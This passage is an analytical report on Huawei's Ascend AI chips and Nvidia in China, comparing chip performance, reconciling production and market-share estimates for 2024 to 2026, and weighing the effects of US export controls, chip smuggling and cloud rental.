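On paper, the fastest 910B beat the A100, which Nvidia had launched in 2020, but slower versions reached only 280 or 313 trillion operations per second. The fastest version's peak speed was 400 trillion, up from 320 trillion for the original 910. CSET found that half of that gain came from a higher clock speed, a quarter from extra arithmetic units, and the rest from counting operations that Huawei had previously left out.

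In a more modest comparison, Huawei executive Wang Tao said in June 2024 that the 910B reached up to 80% of the A100's efficiency in training large language models, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Self-developed AI Chip Challenges NVIDIA* (2024). Silicon UK's *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia* reported that the 910B was 20% better than the A100 in some other tests. If Wang meant the training speed of the fastest 910B, the share of its theoretical speed that the chip reached was only about 62% of the share the A100 reached.

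Software probably explains part of that. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a mature set of tools. Epoch AI, a research group, considers Huawei's equivalent, CANN, years behind. Epoch AI also reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

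The H20's processor was much slower than the 910B's, but its memory was larger and faster. Memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference, when a trained model answers users. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) estimated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the H20 was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

Chinese buyers seem to have treated Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's 910B as alternatives. Nvidia took early orders for the H20 at $12,000–15,000 per card, according to the South China Morning Post's February 2024 article *Tech war*. By May, weak sales had led Nvidia to cut the price to more than 10% below the 910B's, Silicon UK reported, citing Reuters. Sales then recovered, and a Bloomberg article reprinted by IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, estimated them at one million H20s for 2024.

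Huawei's known customers included Baidu, Tencent and the speech recognition company iFLYTEK, according to CSET. TechRadar put Huawei's share of the Chinese market in 2023 at 6%, compared with 90% for Nvidia, but did not say whether these were shares of chips or of revenue.

### How many chips Huawei made in 2024

Huawei doesn't publish its output, so analysts estimate it from factory capacity, purchases of parts and conversations with suppliers. A chip factory prints many copies of a design, called dies, on each silicon wafer, and some of them don't work. The share that do is the yield:

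Working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

The number of working chips depends heavily on yield. Huawei's later 910C combines two 910B dies, and Epoch AI puts each die at about 665 square millimeters, so a standard wafer has room for roughly 80. A factory processing 1,000 such wafers a month would print about 960,000 dies a year. About 192,000 of them would work at a 20% yield, and about 480,000 at a 50% yield.

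Published yields for Huawei's 910B chip vary widely. TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024), citing the South Korean outlet ChosunBiz, gave a yield of about 20% in June 2024. Five months later, Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) gave 50%.

The output estimates for 2024 differ just as much. TrendForce (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips, most of them 910Bs. That estimate comes from adding up the dies and memory available to Huawei.

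Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that also found TSMC dies. Huawei's supposedly domestic supply therefore depended heavily on foreign manufacturing. The lower estimate may count only chips with dies from SMIC, which would explain some of the difference between the estimates.

Neither estimate is large enough for Huawei to have replaced all the sales Nvidia lost in China. At the H20's initial price, 200,000 chips would be worth $2.4–3.0 billion and 507,000 would be worth $6.1–7.6 billion. Nvidia's data center sales to China fell by an estimated $2.0–2.4 billion in one quarter, or $8.0–9.6 billion at an annual rate.

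### Output in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the Commerce Department expected export controls to limit Huawei's AI chip output that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). A month earlier, TechNode (2025) had reported a forecast by a Mizuho Securities analyst. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports a later count of the year's shipments within China by the market research firm IDC, which put Chinese chipmakers' share at 41 percent.

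| Source | When published | Ascend chips in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | February 2025 | 400,000 | Huawei's reported production plan |
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 | Analyst's forecast, with a 910C yield of about 30% |
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | Official testimony |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Supply of dies and memory |
| IDC | April 2026 | 812,000 | Shipments within China |
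| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | Production estimate |

The government's figure was about a quarter of the later estimates. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* says Kessler was describing "production capacity", and he may not have counted chips assembled from stockpiled foreign dies. But that wouldn't explain the whole difference, because Patel and colleagues thought SMIC alone could supply dies for far more than 200,000 chips. Kessler also warned lawmakers that China was "catching up quickly".

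In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations still treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. IDC's count was slightly higher. The agreement around 800,000 is good evidence, but the estimates aren't fully independent because Epoch AI's production model uses some data from SemiAnalysis.

Patel and colleagues expected output to fall in 2026 because Huawei would run out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. The US announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that time. China obtained 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues calculated that Chinese-made HBM would support only 250,000–300,000 more in 2026.

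Huawei avoided the drop partly by using worse memory. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

- **750,000 Ascend 950PRs** with a more plentiful type of memory, which has half the 910C's bandwidth.
- **430,000 Ascend 910Cs** with HBM left over from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025.
- **320,000 Ascend 950DTs**, of which 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM.

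Epoch AI converts these chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same theoretical computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia. In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected Huawei to produce only 1–2% as much computing capacity as the United States. Both figures compare Huawei with production for the whole world, so they don't show who leads in China.

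### Whether Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China

In June 2026, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), reported that Huawei had taken the lead in China's AI chip market. It cited shares from the brokerage Bernstein but did not say whether they measured units or revenue. Nvidia was still ahead in IDC's count for the first half of the year, which TechNode reported in October in *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

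| Period | Source | Nvidia | Huawei | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IDC | 55% | 20% | Units |
| 2025 | Bernstein | about 40% | about 40% | Not stated |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | 34% | 28% | Units |
| 2026, forecast | Bernstein | about 8% | about 50% | Not stated |

Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia shipped 678,000, so Huawei hadn't overtaken Nvidia by units. Chinese companies together may well have overtaken it. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the domestic share above half in July.

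IDC's figure of 678,000 for Nvidia is puzzling because the company described itself as effectively shut out of China's market for data center computing in January 2026. IDC didn't say which products it counted or whether they included banned chips such as the B200 and B300, according to the Chinese news article *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网, 2026). The figure could include old stock, less powerful cards and smuggled chips.

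Whether Nvidia or Huawei leads in computing power also depends on Nvidia's mix of H20s and H200s. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Ascend made in 2026 equals about 0.6 of an H100, so Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal roughly 340,000 H100s. If Nvidia's chips were all H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's computing speed, they would equal 100,000 H100s. If they were all H200s, which match the H100's speed, Nvidia would have about twice Huawei's total.

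These shares reflect government policy as well as customers' preferences. Beijing has pushed government agencies and companies to use domestic chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Chinese companies also need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Feith told senators that China hadn't received any H200s by April 2026, four months after Washington agreed to allow them, and that Chinese resistance might be as much to blame as US licensing. Patel and colleagues similarly attributed weak interest in the H20 to government pressure. Nobody has separated the effect of that pressure from the effect of the US rules.

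### Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Nvidia's reported China revenue doesn't include smuggled chips, but smuggling was probably small in the first nine months of fiscal 2024. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800.

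Later estimates are large but very uncertain. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Part of their evidence was 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but the CNAS paper called this data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate.

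Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were diverted to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power. The lower end is better supported, because indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, though customs records don't show which chips the servers contained.

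The largest prosecution also involves Malaysia. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder and board director of the server maker Super Micro. Feith told senators that the prosecutors alleged a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips through Malaysia to China. If the allegation is true, the scheme was worth about a quarter of Nvidia's reported China revenue for fiscal 2024.

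Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, rented Nvidia's newest chips from Oracle and Google and trained its Seed models in the United States. Such rentals were generally legal.

The amount of US compute that China rents through the cloud is unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a researcher's post from May 2026, estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound is slightly above Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

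The October 2023 rule also restricted advanced chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but Feith said a gap opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed those restrictions. Subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could then apparently buy the chips until the Bureau of Industry and Security stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a license.

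A US rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Did the export controls help Huawei?

Huang has repeatedly said that US policy forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. The timing of Nvidia's decline in China gives his claim some support. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market in 2023, when it could still sell chips designed for China, and 34% of units in the first half of 2026. Baidu's 2023 order from Huawei also fits his argument.

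The threat of export controls also changed Chinese policy. Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, wrote that after the US sanctioned the Chinese telecom company ZTE in April 2018, Beijing told local governments to do everything they could for the chip industry. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign involving more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain. No significant US export controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear of future ones.

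Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the US imposed them. It published its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015. Feith noted that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable US controls, and argued that relaxing the chip rules would only subsidize Chinese development. Allen made a similar comparison but cautioned that it couldn't prove what would have happened without controls.

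Beijing's ambitions alone don't explain the timing, since Nvidia still dominated the market eight years after the 2015 plan. But earlier US controls may have helped Nvidia stay dominant. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, a year before Nvidia began selling the A100, and was preparing to benefit from a Communist Party order that government agencies replace foreign technology within three years. Then the 2020 controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it couldn't meet demand. Allen counted Nvidia among the main beneficiaries of those controls.

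The disagreement is partly about different controls. Limits on Nvidia's sales remove Huawei's strongest competitor, while limits on chipmaking tools and memory make it harder for Huawei to fill the gap. McGuire (2025) called the controls on tools the most decisive leverage the United States has. In 2018, SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits, but export controls prevented its delivery. Allen said SMIC had since been stuck at the 7-nanometer generation of chips.

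Nvidia disputes that Chinese suppliers are so constrained. A spokesperson told The Wire China that the suppliers' ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale was "a fact", shown by leading Chinese models that run well on domestic hardware. Such models are evidence that the chips are useful, but not that Huawei can make enough of them. McGuire estimates that 800,000 910Cs would equal only 5.3% of the processing power Nvidia produced in 2025, but Huawei doesn't need to match Nvidia's worldwide output to lead in China.

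Strong evidence shows that supply limits Huawei, though its main shortage in 2025 was of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million 910Cs that year, more than Huawei could equip with HBM. Controls on chipmaking tools still matter because Chinese memory makers also need advanced equipment, but the HBM stockpile shows how much a month's delay in enforcement can weaken a control.

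IDC's figures also suggest that Huawei made up at most about half of the drop in Nvidia's chip shipments in China. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips there in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more of its Ascend chips.

Demand in China still exceeds supply, so keeping Nvidia out raises Huawei's market share immediately but can't raise its output until it gets more parts. Over several years, guaranteed customers could help Huawei pay for new factories and improve its CANN software, as Chinese developers find and fix problems. Epoch AI considers that process possible but still at an early stage, and Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.
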